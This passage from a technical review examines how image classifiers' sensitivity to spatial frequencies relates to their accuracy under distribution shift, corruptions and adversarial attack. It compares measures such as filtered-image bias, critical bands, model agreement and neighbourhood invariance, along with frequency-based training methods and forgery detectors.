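
### Accuracy on filtered images

A low-pass filter blurs an image. A high-pass filter keeps only the waves above a cutoff frequency, which leaves faint fine detail that people can rarely recognise. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered the ImageNet test images at cutoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the spectrum. They divided a network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the originals and averaged the four ratios for each type of filter. The average for low-pass images is the network's low-frequency bias, and the average for high-pass images is its high-frequency bias.

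The original ResNet-50, for example, has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2% and a low-frequency bias of 0.63, so it classifies about 48% of the low-pass images correctly. The table compares it with seven other networks, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | ImageNet-C | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 41.1 | 18.4 |
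| SwAV, which learns without labels | 75.3 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 41.5 | 14.8 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 54.4 | 32.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
| PRIME, another augmentation | 76.9 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| Noisy images | 67.2 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| Mild adversarial training | 74.1 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 42.0 | 61.2 |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.5 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 28.8 | 52.6 |

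Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with any group except adversarial robustness, where a higher bias went with higher accuracy. The spread of accuracies at similar bias in the table may explain this. DeepAugment, noisy images and strong adversarial training all give a low-frequency bias between 0.77 and 0.79, but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranges from 54.4% to 28.8%.

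Among networks trained without adversarial training, those with a higher low-frequency bias tended to do moderately better in every group except the in-distribution one. Among the adversarially trained networks, in-distribution accuracy and robustness to corruptions fell as the bias rose. In the published values for these 15 networks, the rank correlation between low-frequency bias and ordinary ImageNet accuracy is about −0.99. Accuracy under attack rose to 66.4% at a bias of 0.74, then fell to 52.6% at 0.78.

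Part of the rise in bias comes from dividing by accuracy on ordinary images. The network with the weakest adversarial training classifies about 47% of low-pass images correctly, and the one with the strongest about 43%. The second network has the higher low-frequency bias despite doing worse on low-pass images, because its accuracy on ordinary images has fallen even further.

High-frequency bias had moderate to strong positive correlations with the in-distribution, robustness and concept groups, and a negative one with adversarial robustness. The positive correlations were the most surprising result, because people get almost nothing from high-frequency images, and a network that can use them might be expected to rely on fragile cues. Even the best network recognised only about 9% of these images, and the benefit of high-frequency bias levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.

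Some of this correlation comes from mixing two groups of networks. Thirteen of the 15 adversarially trained networks have a high-frequency bias that rounds to 0.00, and their accuracy on ImageNet-C never exceeds 42.1%, while the best of the other networks reaches 59.5%. But the link also appears among the 12 networks trained with augmentation. Their published values give a rank correlation with ImageNet-C accuracy of about 0.83 for high-frequency bias, 0.66 for low-frequency bias and 0.47 for ImageNet accuracy. The sample is small, and half of these networks have the same rounded high-frequency bias of 0.01.

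This is compatible with the idea that relying on fine detail makes a network vulnerable to noise, since only a few of the corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise. A network trained with NoisyMix, an augmentation method that includes noise, reached 54.2% on ImageNet-C with a high-frequency bias of 0.01, so a network can be robust to corruptions without using much high-frequency information. Gavrikov and Keuper also warn that a high bias may come from frequency shortcuts, which are accidental regularities in the dataset. They consider this explanation incomplete because the correlation holds on several very different test sets.

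Frequency bias also differs from a preference for texture over shape. To measure shape bias, the researchers used images whose outline and texture suggest different classes, such as a bear with the texture of a clock, and counted how often a correct answer followed the outline. Shape bias and low-frequency bias had a rank correlation of 0.66. But the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had a very high shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency bias of 0.56, below that of the original ResNet-50.

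Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a better general predictor than any of these measures. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the other test sets averaged 0.79, excluding Stylized-ImageNet and the attack. A smaller check on ViT-B/16 transformers trained only on ImageNet agreed with the ResNet-50 results.

### The critical band

A network's critical band is the range of image frequencies where added noise most impairs its ability to recognise objects. Subramanian and colleagues first compared networks' critical bands with people's in 2023. They found that people use a band about one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest), while networks use wider bands.

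Gavrikov and Keuper converted the test images to greyscale, reduced their contrast, and added noise of various strengths at one frequency at a time. They marked the combinations of frequency and noise strength where the network's accuracy fell below half its level on the low-contrast images without noise. They fitted a bell curve to the marked region, which gave a bandwidth, a centre frequency and a peak sensitivity to noise.

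Networks with narrower bands generally did better on the in-distribution and robustness tests, while networks with wider bands did better under adversarial attack. The centre frequency did not correlate with performance on any group of tests. Peak sensitivity was close to 1 for most networks, so it hardly distinguished between them.

Bandwidth is also a coarse measure. At least 12 of the 48 networks have exactly the same fitted value, 4.74, although their accuracy on ImageNet-C ranges from 37.8% to 55.3%. The correlations also depend on the procedure. Subramanian and colleagues used about 30 images per condition, sorted them into 16 broad classes, and compared accuracy with a fixed threshold of 50%. When Gavrikov and Keuper repeated that procedure, the correlations disappeared except among adversarially trained networks.

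### Why filters and paths can disagree

A filter test removes part of an image and checks whether the network can still classify it correctly. An amplitude or phase path replaces part of the image with material from another photograph and checks whether the network's answer changes. Therefore, only the filter test needs labels for the ordinary test images.

Two networks can get the same score on one test and different scores on the other. Suppose each network adds up points for "cat" and "dog". On a photograph of a cat, network A gives "cat" 4 points for the low frequencies and 5 for the high ones, while network B gives it 9 for the low frequencies and none for the high ones. Both answer "cat" on a low-pass image, so they have the same low-frequency bias.

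Now suppose a path gradually replaces the low frequencies with those of a dog. After a fraction λ of the path, network A scores "cat" at 9 − 4λ and "dog" at 4λ, so it predicts "cat" throughout. Network B scores "cat" at 9 − 9λ and "dog" at 9λ, so it switches to "dog" halfway. On a path of 100 images, CD is 100 for A and about 50 for B.

The example also suggests how a network could have both a high-frequency bias and a good path score. Network A can recognise the cat from fine detail alone, so its answer stays stable when the low frequencies change. On ImageNet, phase paths alter only the lowest 20% of frequencies, so a network like A should have a high phase CD. Whether real networks behave this way is unknown, because Gavrikov and Keuper did not compute HFF or CD.

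They released the weights of all 48 networks. These include three trained with Stylized-ImageNet, one with AugMix and one with DeepAugment, the same mix of methods as the five robust ResNet-50s in the Fourier study. Measuring amplitude CD on all 48 would show whether its success with the Fourier study's five extends to other ways of training the same architecture.

Like CD, the filter test can give a useless network a good score. A network that assigns every image the same label has low- and high-frequency biases of 1, because filtering cannot change its accuracy.

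### Contrast sensitivity in multimodal language models

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test from research on human vision to measure the faintest pattern a model can detect at each image frequency. They tested eight open models that answer written questions about images.

1. Filter random noise so that it contains only a narrow band of frequencies, and make versions at 160 contrast levels from zero upwards.
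2. Show the model each image and ask whether it contains a pattern, with the answer limited to yes or no.
3. For each frequency, fit a smooth curve to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c. The curve is P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β), where α sets its position and β its steepness.
4. Find the contrast at which the model says "yes" half the time. The sensitivity at that frequency is 1 divided by this contrast.

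For example, if α is 0.05 and β is 2, the threshold contrast is about 0.042 and the sensitivity is about 24. A model with twice the threshold contrast has half the sensitivity.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then tested whether these sensitivities predict which frequency bands a model is vulnerable in. They asked two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, to classify images from Imagenette, which contains ten easy ImageNet classes. They either added noise in a single frequency band or weakened a single band of the original image. They adjusted the strength so that every altered image differed from its original by the same root-mean-square error. Without this control, low-frequency filtering would do more damage simply because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

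Each model lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies where it was most sensitive. Filtering gave the same pattern with smaller losses. The more sensitive model also lost more accuracy.

This supports the general idea that frequency sensitivity can predict failures, but the evidence is limited. The researchers used two models from one family, chosen because their sensitivity peaked at intermediate frequencies, and compared the curves by eye without calculating a correlation. They also compared frequencies within a model, whereas predicting OOD accuracy requires comparing models on the same shift.

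The measurements were also unstable in some models. When the researchers repeated the test with 25 wordings of the question, the answers of the InternVL2.5 models changed considerably. A measured sensitivity therefore depends on how a model interprets the question as well as on what it can see.

### Agreement between pairs of models

Some predictors use images from the shifted distribution instead of a Fourier transform. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that when ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line, ID and OOD agreement (how often two networks give the same answer) also lie on a line, and that for neural networks the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.

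On CIFAR-10.1, for example, the accuracy line on the probit scale has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% ID accuracy (a probit of 1.645), the agreement line predicts an OOD accuracy of 88.6%, and the accuracy line, which requires labelled OOD images, predicts 87.9%.

A refined version also uses the particular network's own agreement with the others. For every pair of networks, it assumes that

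average probit of OOD accuracy = probit of OOD agreement + a × (average probit of ID accuracy − probit of ID agreement),

where a is the slope of the agreement line. Each pair gives one equation, and each network has one unknown accuracy, so the method needs at least three networks to solve for them all. Snapshots from a single training run can serve as the other networks, although the estimates are then slightly worse.

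The average error of the refined version was 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 1.5 on the fog corruption of CIFAR-10-C, but about 5 points on Camelyon17 and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs. Users can detect such cases without labels by checking how well a straight line fits OOD agreement. On Camelyon17 the line accounts for only 23% of the variation, which indicates that OOD accuracy is probably off the line too.

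### Constancy among an image's neighbours

*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2022) measures how consistently a network labels slightly altered copies of an image. The network labels each test image and ten randomly transformed copies of it, and the score is the share of those 11 images that receive the most common label. If the network labels nine "cat" and two "dog", the score is 9/11, or 0.82. The network's neighbourhood invariance is the average score over the shifted test set.

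Like CD, the measure from Ng and colleagues scores the stability of predicted labels without checking whether they are correct. Ng and colleagues alter images from the shifted distribution, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues alter ordinary test images. Amplitude CD could also be computed on unlabelled shifted images, and a comparison would show whether the Fourier edit or the choice of images matters more.

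Neighbourhood invariance, with RandAugment as the transformation, had an average R² of 0.90 on shifts among CIFAR-10 and three related datasets, and 0.71 on six ImageNet shifts. Two predictors based on the network's confidence had about 0.65 and 0.61. The difference was larger on ImageNet-A, where neighbourhood invariance had an R² of 0.58 and the confidence-based predictors had at most 0.21.

The measure is better at ranking networks than at estimating their accuracy. A straight line that converted the scores into accuracies was wrong by an average of 12 points on the six ImageNet shifts and 31 points on ImageNet-A.

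R² also depends on the choice of transformation. On the CIFAR-10 group, random flips and crops lowered it from 0.90 to 0.42, probably because cropping a small image sometimes removes the object. Ng and colleagues suggest checking how much a transformation increases the network's uncertainty, since harmful ones tend to increase it most.

Neighbourhood invariance can also fail to predict accuracy when the shift is severe. A network that gives every shifted image the same label is perfectly consistent, even if its accuracy is low. Ng and colleagues tested this with an artificial task, training networks on points near a sphere's north pole to tell whether each point lay inside or outside the sphere. The correlation between invariance and accuracy was close to zero when the test points were a quarter of the way to the south pole, and negative when they were further away.

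### What access to the shifted images adds

The methods need different data, which affects when developers can use them.

| Predictor | Ordinary test images | Images from the shift | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path metrics (HFF and CD) | Unlabelled | None | None |
| Filtered-image bias and critical band | Labelled | None | None |
| Contrast sensitivity | None | None | Artificial noise images |
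| Agreement | Labelled | Unlabelled | At least three networks |
| Neighbourhood invariance | None for ranking | Unlabelled | Transformations that preserve the label |

The path metrics can forecast a model's accuracy under a shift before the model encounters it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how such forecasts let developers find likely failures and refine a model before releasing it. Agreement and neighbourhood invariance, by contrast, require images from the new setting.

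*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both of these methods and eight other label-free predictors on 29 shifts. Its ImageNet results cover 109 pretrained networks from Torchvision, the library that also supplied 28 of the 33 non-CLIP networks in the Fourier study. For ImageNet accuracy and amplitude CD, the table shows the absolute Pearson correlation (the square root of R²) across the Fourier study's 33 non-CLIP networks. For the other two predictors, it shows rank correlations across the 109 networks in *ODP-Bench*.

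| Shift | ImageNet accuracy | Amplitude CD | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| ObjectNet | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

Amplitude CD did about as well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as the methods that use the shifted images. This is impressive for a measure computed without any drawings, but the comparison is rough because the networks and the kind of correlation differ. The five robust ResNet-50s may also help CD on these two sets, since three of them were trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles.

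Yu and colleagues also show why R² can mislead in such comparisons. In one of their tests, a few very inaccurate networks raised R² to 0.91, although the rank correlation was only 0.48. The ImageNet networks in the Fourier study include AlexNet, which is far less accurate than the rest, so rank correlations for HFF and CD would be a useful check.

Even with access to the shifted images, the ten predictors often failed on natural shifts, though they mostly did well on synthetic corruptions. On Camelyon17, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.64 for agreement and −0.51 for neighbourhood invariance, so of two networks, the one with the better score was usually less accurate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures to relying only on the network under test, whose predictions become biased under a shift, and adds a large general-purpose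 model as a second source of evidence.

The path metrics have a different limitation, which is that they give each network one score regardless of the shift. They therefore always rank two networks in the same order, but the correct order can depend on the shift. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained ResNet-18 beats the AugMix one on Gaussian noise but loses to it on fog, so no single score can rank them correctly on both corruptions. A separate score for each frequency band could, as long as the user knows which band the shift affects. The next section describes a band-by-band path measure for CLIP.

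## Training interventions that change frequency sensitivity

The studies above compare networks that already differ in many ways, so they cannot show whether low sensitivity to amplitude or phase makes a network robust or only accompanies robustness. A stronger test is to change a network's sensitivity and see whether its accuracy on shifted images changes as predicted. Several training methods aim to change sensitivity, but their developers mostly measured only accuracy. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 also measured sensitivity, and in both, some kinds of robustness got worse when sensitivity moved in the direction that was predicted to help.

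### Amplitude–phase recombination

In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced amplitude–phase recombination, a training method based on their hybrid image of a revolver and a jigsaw puzzle. Its paired version has four steps.

1. Draw two training images at random, for example a cat and a truck.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each image and split it into amplitudes and phases.
3. Combine the phases of the cat with the amplitudes of the truck, and apply the inverse transform to get a new image.
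4. Label the new image "cat" and train the network on it along with the ordinary images.

A single-image version takes the phases and the amplitudes from two randomly altered copies of the same picture. The full method uses both versions.

The hybrid in step 3 is the same kind of image as the endpoint of an ImageNet amplitude path. The method therefore trains the network to keep its label at the end of such a path, so the network's amplitude CD should rise almost automatically. A higher CD after this training would be weak evidence of robustness by itself, just as Mixup training makes HFF on pixel paths harder to interpret.

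The usual summary of results on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), which is the network's error on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. The paired version reduced a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 69.3, and the full method reduced it to 65.0. On CIFAR-10-C, the error averaged over four architectures fell from 29.0% to 10.0%, compared with 12.5% for AugMix.

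These gains were spread over the frequency bands, unlike those from training on noisy images. Error relative to AlexNet's fell from 79 to 55 on Gaussian noise and from 75 to 49 on fog, but stayed at 80 on zoom blur.

Chen and colleagues also varied how much the network had to rely on phase. They gave it two outputs, one for the class that supplied the phases and one for the class that supplied the amplitudes, and changed the weight on each. Accuracy on corrupted images rose with the weight on the phase output. This is better evidence than a single comparison between two training methods, because the training images stayed the same and only the weights on the outputs changed. But the experiment did not measure how the network's predictions change along a path.

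### Exchanging frequency bands

*HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) swaps frequency bands as well as amplitudes between training images. It blurs one image slightly, keeping its low frequencies, and adds the high frequencies of another, obtained by subtracting a blurred copy from the original. The combined image takes the label of the blurred image. In the full method, the blurred part also often receives the amplitudes of a third image.

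*Robustmix* (Ngnawé, Abemgnigni and colleagues, 2023) extends Mixup by blending the low frequencies of two images in one proportion and the high frequencies in another, then weighting the labels by each band's share of the energy. For example, if the low band holds 95% of the energy and is 80% cat and 20% dog, while the high band is 10% cat and 90% dog, the label is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5% cat and 23.5% dog. The network can therefore gain little by relying on high frequencies.

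The table gives the ResNet-50 results from the three papers.

| Study | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Standard | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| | Amplitude–phase recombination | 75.6 | 65.0 |
| Yucel and colleagues | Standard | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| | Amplitude–phase recombination | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| | HybridAugment++ | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| | HybridAugment++ with stronger blur | 74.5 | 65.8 |
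| Ngnawé and colleagues | Standard | 76.3 | 78.1 |
| | Mixup | 78.2 | 67.5 |
| | RobustMix | 77.1 | 61.2 |

Amplitude–phase recombination has an mCE of 65.0 in its own paper and 68.9 in the HybridAugment++ paper, so small differences between the studies mean little. The results were among the best of their time for networks trained only on ImageNet, but they are now mainly of historical interest because ImageNet-C is a weak test for web-trained models.

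When Ngnawé and colleagues weighted the labels by the position of the cutoff instead of by energy, the mCE of RobustMix rose from 61.2 to 67.7, almost the same as for ordinary Mixup. RobustMix's advantage over Mixup therefore seems to come from favouring low frequencies, as intended.

Stronger blur makes HybridAugment++ rely more on low frequencies. It lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 67.3 to 65.8, but raised the error from 52.2% to 53.4% on a second set of ImageNet corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Yucel and colleagues suggest that different frequency bands dominate in the two sets. If so, the best amount of low-frequency reliance depends on the distribution shift.

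### Did the training change sensitivity?

To check whether RobustMix had changed the network's use of frequencies, Ngnawé and colleagues removed more and more of the high frequencies from the ImageNet test images. The RobustMix network lost less accuracy than a Mixup network. This is a filter test like Gavrikov and Keuper's, so its result may not agree with a path metric.

The three papers do not report HFF or CD before and after training, so their gains are consistent with the Fourier hypothesis but do not test it. One could test Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' metrics by training networks with different amounts of amplitude swapping and checking whether those with the largest rise in CD also had the largest rise in effective robustness. The comparison would also have to include networks trained with other kinds of augmentation, because amplitude swapping directly raises CD.

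### A path measure for each frequency band

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) changed CLIP models and measured their path sensitivity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to represent simple functions, and the spectral bias described earlier is one form of it. An existing measure of simplicity bias adds up the changes in a model's output along a pixel path, but Chang and colleagues object that this confuses a simple function with a weak one.

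Their argument uses a Taylor expansion. If an input moves by at most ε, the output changes by at most

|f′(x)|·ε + (M₂/2!)·ε² + (M₃/3!)·ε³ + …,

where M₂, M₃ and so on are bounds on the size of the higher derivatives. A large change can come from the higher derivatives, which make a function complicated, or simply from a steep slope. For example, the straight line 2x changes by 2 in total between x = 0 and x = 1. The function 0.1·sin(8πx) completes four waves in the same interval, but its rises and falls add up to only 1.6. The old measure would therefore score the straight line as the more complex function.

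HFF is partly exposed to the same objection because it depends on confidence, but CD is not.

The new measure has six steps.

1. Choose two images from different classes.
2. Use the Fourier transform to split each image into a low band (0–25% of the maximum frequency), a middle band (25–80%) and a high band (80–100%).
3. For each band, build a path that gradually replaces that band of the first image with the same band of the second, leaving the rest of the first image unchanged.
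4. Run the model on each image of the path and record its raw score, or logit, for the labelled class.
5. Add up the sizes of all the changes between neighbouring images, and divide by the distance between the two images' contents in that band. The average over many pairs is the sensitivity for the band.
6. Divide the low-band sensitivity by the high-band one. A higher ratio means a stronger preference for low frequencies.

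Multiplying all of a model's logits by a constant changes both sensitivities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The objection to the old measure therefore doesn't apply to the ratio.

The new ratio shows which image frequencies affect the model, but not how smoothly its output varies. If the logit moves in only one direction along a path, its changes add up to the difference between its values at the two ends, whether it moved gradually or all at once. Chang and colleagues treat reliance on low image frequencies as a sign of a simple function, which is plausible but an additional assumption.

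The path formula also seems to contain an error. It is printed as x₁ + (1 − λ)b₁ + λb₂, where x₁ is the first image and b₁ and b₂ are the two images' contents in the chosen band. At λ = 0 this gives x₁ + b₁, which contains the band twice, and at λ = 1 it gives x₁ + b₂, which contains the band from both images. To match the description in the text, the formula should be x₁ − b₁ + (1 − λ)b₁ + λb₂. The paper's diagram also describes replacing the band, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula. Anyone repeating the measurement would need the corrected version, because doubling the low band of a photograph roughly doubles its brightness and contrast.

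### Smoother activations in CLIP

Chang and colleagues modified the networks to strengthen their preference for low frequencies. In CLIP's ResNets, they replaced every ReLU with a smooth version whose parameter β sets how gradually it bends near zero. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values make the function smoother. Vision transformers do not use ReLU, so for those models the researchers multiplied the learned scale in every normalisation layer, which standardises the signals inside the network, by a constant γ. A smaller γ should make the network compute a simpler function.

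They then fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and tested it on shifted images. The corrupted images have severity 3 out of 5. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50, with accuracies in per cent.

| | β = 1.0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old measure | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Low-band sensitivity | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| High-band sensitivity | 2.06 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
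| Low-to-high ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Contrast | 88.9 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| Defocus blur | 92.3 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Impulse noise | 55.9 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 55.4 |
| Shot noise | 38.6 | 35.2 | 38.8 | 26.2 |

The intervention worked as planned on sensitivity. High-band sensitivity fell by a third and low-band sensitivity hardly moved, while the old measure registered nothing.

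Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose by 2.1 points, but much of this may come from the higher ID accuracy. The CIFAR-10.1 line reported in *Agreement-on-the-Line* predicts a gain of about 1.2 points when CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 96.0% to 96.7%. The remaining 0.9 points, or 18 of the 2,000 images, are a gain in effective robustness. At β = 0.6 the ratio rose slightly further, to 2.42, but accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 fell back to 91.2%.

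On shot noise, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 26.2%. Shot noise is a high-frequency corruption, and the network had become less sensitive to high frequencies, so the simple theory predicts higher accuracy. The drop was not steady, and accuracy at β = 0.8 was as good as at the start. But shot-noise accuracy also fell in the other two networks when Chang and colleagues strengthened those networks' preference for low frequencies.

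| Network | Setting | Low-to-high ratio | CIFAR-10.1 | Impulse noise | Shot noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | β = 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2 | 55.9 | 38.6 |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3 | 55.4 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1.0 | 0.57 | 91.6 | 65.3 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 47.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | γ = 1.0 | 3.18 | 93.9 | 87.4 | 72.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 94.7 | 89.1 | 63.1 |

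A fall of 8 to 12 points in three different networks is hard to attribute to chance. But accuracy on impulse noise, which is also high-frequency, stayed about the same or improved.

The ratio also fails to rank the unmodified networks by accuracy. The ResNet-101 has the lowest ratio of the three, yet it is more accurate than the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.1 and 17 points more accurate on shot noise.

### Why lower high-frequency sensitivity did not protect against noise

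One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged sevenfold for these CLIP models, which take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The highest-frequency wave in the original repeats every 2 pixels. After enlargement it repeats every 14, which is about 14% of the new maximum frequency. If Chang and colleagues split the images into frequency bands after enlarging them, nearly all of the noise fell in the low band, where smoothing did not change the sensitivity.

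This would explain why the smoother networks were not better protected, but not why they did worse. It would also mean that the enlarged images contain almost nothing in the high band, so the measure becomes unstable there because it divides by a very small distance. Chang and colleagues suspect that numerical instability caused an odd jump in the ResNet-101's high-band sensitivity at β = 0.8. Repeating the measurement on photographs with real detail at 224 by 224 pixels would avoid the problem.

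Like HFF and CD, the band measure does not use the correct label, so a network can score well on it and still depend on cues that noise destroys.

### Wildlife photographs and other tasks

The best setting also differed between datasets. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on iWildCam, where the shifted photographs come from new camera locations, and scored them by macro-F1, which gives every species equal weight. Averaged over ordinary and shifted photographs, the best β was 0.9 for both ResNets, compared with 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and its re-collected versions. For the transformer, the best γ was 1.1 on iWildCam and 0.9 on the CIFAR sets, so on iWildCam it did best with a weaker preference for low frequencies than the original network had.

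Chang and colleagues speculate that small CIFAR images hold most of their meaning in low frequencies, while telling species apart takes finer detail. The scores on the shifted photographs alone are less clear. The ResNet-50 scored 27.4 at β = 1.0, 27.0 at 0.9 and 28.0 at 0.8, so 0.9, its supposed best setting, was the worst of the three on new locations. The ResNet-101 improved from 27.5 to 30.9 at 0.9.

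Smoothing without fine-tuning gave similarly mixed results. It raised the ResNet-50's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 73.5% at β = 0.94, but no amount of smoothing improved the ResNet-101. This gain is somewhat optimistic if the researchers chose the best β on the same images they used to measure the reported accuracy.

Smoothing usually made the networks easier to attack. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.2% at β = 1.0 to 26.6% at β = 0.7. Gavrikov and Keuper instead found that low-frequency bias correlated with higher accuracy under attack, but adversarial training could have raised both in their networks.

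### Separating frequency reliance from robustness to attacks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether changes in frequency reliance explain robustness to adversarial attacks. They used neural guidance, which trains a network to classify images while making its internal representations resemble human brain activity. The brain scans came from seven successive areas of the human object-recognition pathway. Guidance from later areas had made networks more robust to attacks, and one proposed explanation was that it shifts their reliance towards low image frequencies.

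The networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes. Seven were guided by different brain areas and four were controls, including an unguided baseline and a network guided by random signals. To measure frequency reliance, Shao and colleagues attacked each network and took the Fourier transform of the successful perturbations. Because the size of a perturbation is limited, its power is concentrated where the network is most sensitive, so the share of power in a frequency band estimates the network's reliance on that band.

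They then computed the rank correlation between the change in reliance on each band and the gain in robustness, both relative to the baseline.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Subramanian and colleagues found that people rely on the one-octave band from 28 to 56 cycles. Judging by the correlations alone, shifting a network's reliance towards this band looks like an excellent way to make it robust.

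Shao and colleagues trained new networks without any brain data. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which they had scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band, leaving structure intact only inside it. One condition preserved the band that people use, and three preserved low-frequency bands of different widths. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights and tested them under PGD attacks of seven strengths.

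The training shifted reliance towards the chosen bands, but robustness did not change in line with the correlations. Networks pushed towards the human band became less robust, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Networks pushed towards low frequencies gained little or no robustness, although their reliance had shifted much further than that of the guided networks. Training on a mixture of images that preserved one band or the other also left the networks less robust than the baseline.

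Shao and colleagues then did the reverse, scrambling only the human band. Robustness fell, but less than when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. They also compared each network's representations with the brain scans and found that pushing networks towards a frequency band made them little or no more brain-like. They conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, not the main cause of the robustness.

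The result concerns deliberate attacks on small networks, not natural shifts, and scrambled training images may weaken a network in ways unrelated to frequency reliance. It still shows that a rank correlation of 0.98 can coexist with a causal effect in the opposite direction. In the correlational study, the choice of brain area changed both frequency reliance and robustness. The mixing weight α could similarly have changed both sensitivity and accuracy among the CLIP models in the Fourier study.

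### Forgery detectors

Reducing reliance on high frequencies clearly helped in one task, detecting faces made by image generators. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, found that generated faces differ from photographs mostly at high frequencies, and that each generator leaves its own pattern there. A detector that learns one generator's pattern can miss faces from another. Their ResNet-18 detector, trained on ProGAN faces, detected 99.9% of new ProGAN faces but only 12.3% of StyleGAN faces.

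In one experiment, four detectors of generated faces were trained and tested on images with the high frequencies removed. The more that was removed, the worse the detectors did on faces from the generator used in training. But two of them, ResNet-18 and Xception, became markedly better at detecting faces from the other generator and faces that were compressed, noisy or attacked.

They also developed a way to keep the fine detail but remove the telltale pattern. It rescales the high-frequency amplitudes of each fake image to match those of similar photographs, then passes the image through a network trained to reconstruct real faces. The table shows the percentage of fakes that the ResNet-18 caught, with and without this processing applied to both the training and test images.

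| Test images | Original detector | With processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained and tested on ProGAN | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Trained on ProGAN, tested on StyleGAN | 12.3 | 81.1 |
| Trained on StyleGAN, tested on ProGAN | 31.4 | 86.1 |
| ProGAN faces with added noise | 60.8 | 87.5 |
| ProGAN faces after JPEG compression | 45.9 | 87.3 |

The difference from the CLIP results may come from what the high frequencies contain. In a generated face, the high-frequency pattern comes from the program that made the image, so it becomes misleading when the program changes. In a photograph, fine detail such as fur often belongs to the object, so a network that ignores it loses useful information. Gavrikov and Keuper found positive correlations between high-frequency bias and accuracy on several kinds of shifted photographs, which fits this explanation.

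Liu and colleagues also tested a small detector after each training epoch. Its performance on unfamiliar fakes improved for about six epochs and then declined. They attribute the decline to spectral bias, but they would need to link spectral bias, which concerns function frequency, to the patterns in fake faces, which are described by image frequency. Ordinary overfitting to one generator would also produce this curve.

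The detection rates count only fake images, so a detector that called every picture fake would score 100%. The gains would be more convincing if the table also showed the share of real photographs that the processed detectors wrongly flagged.
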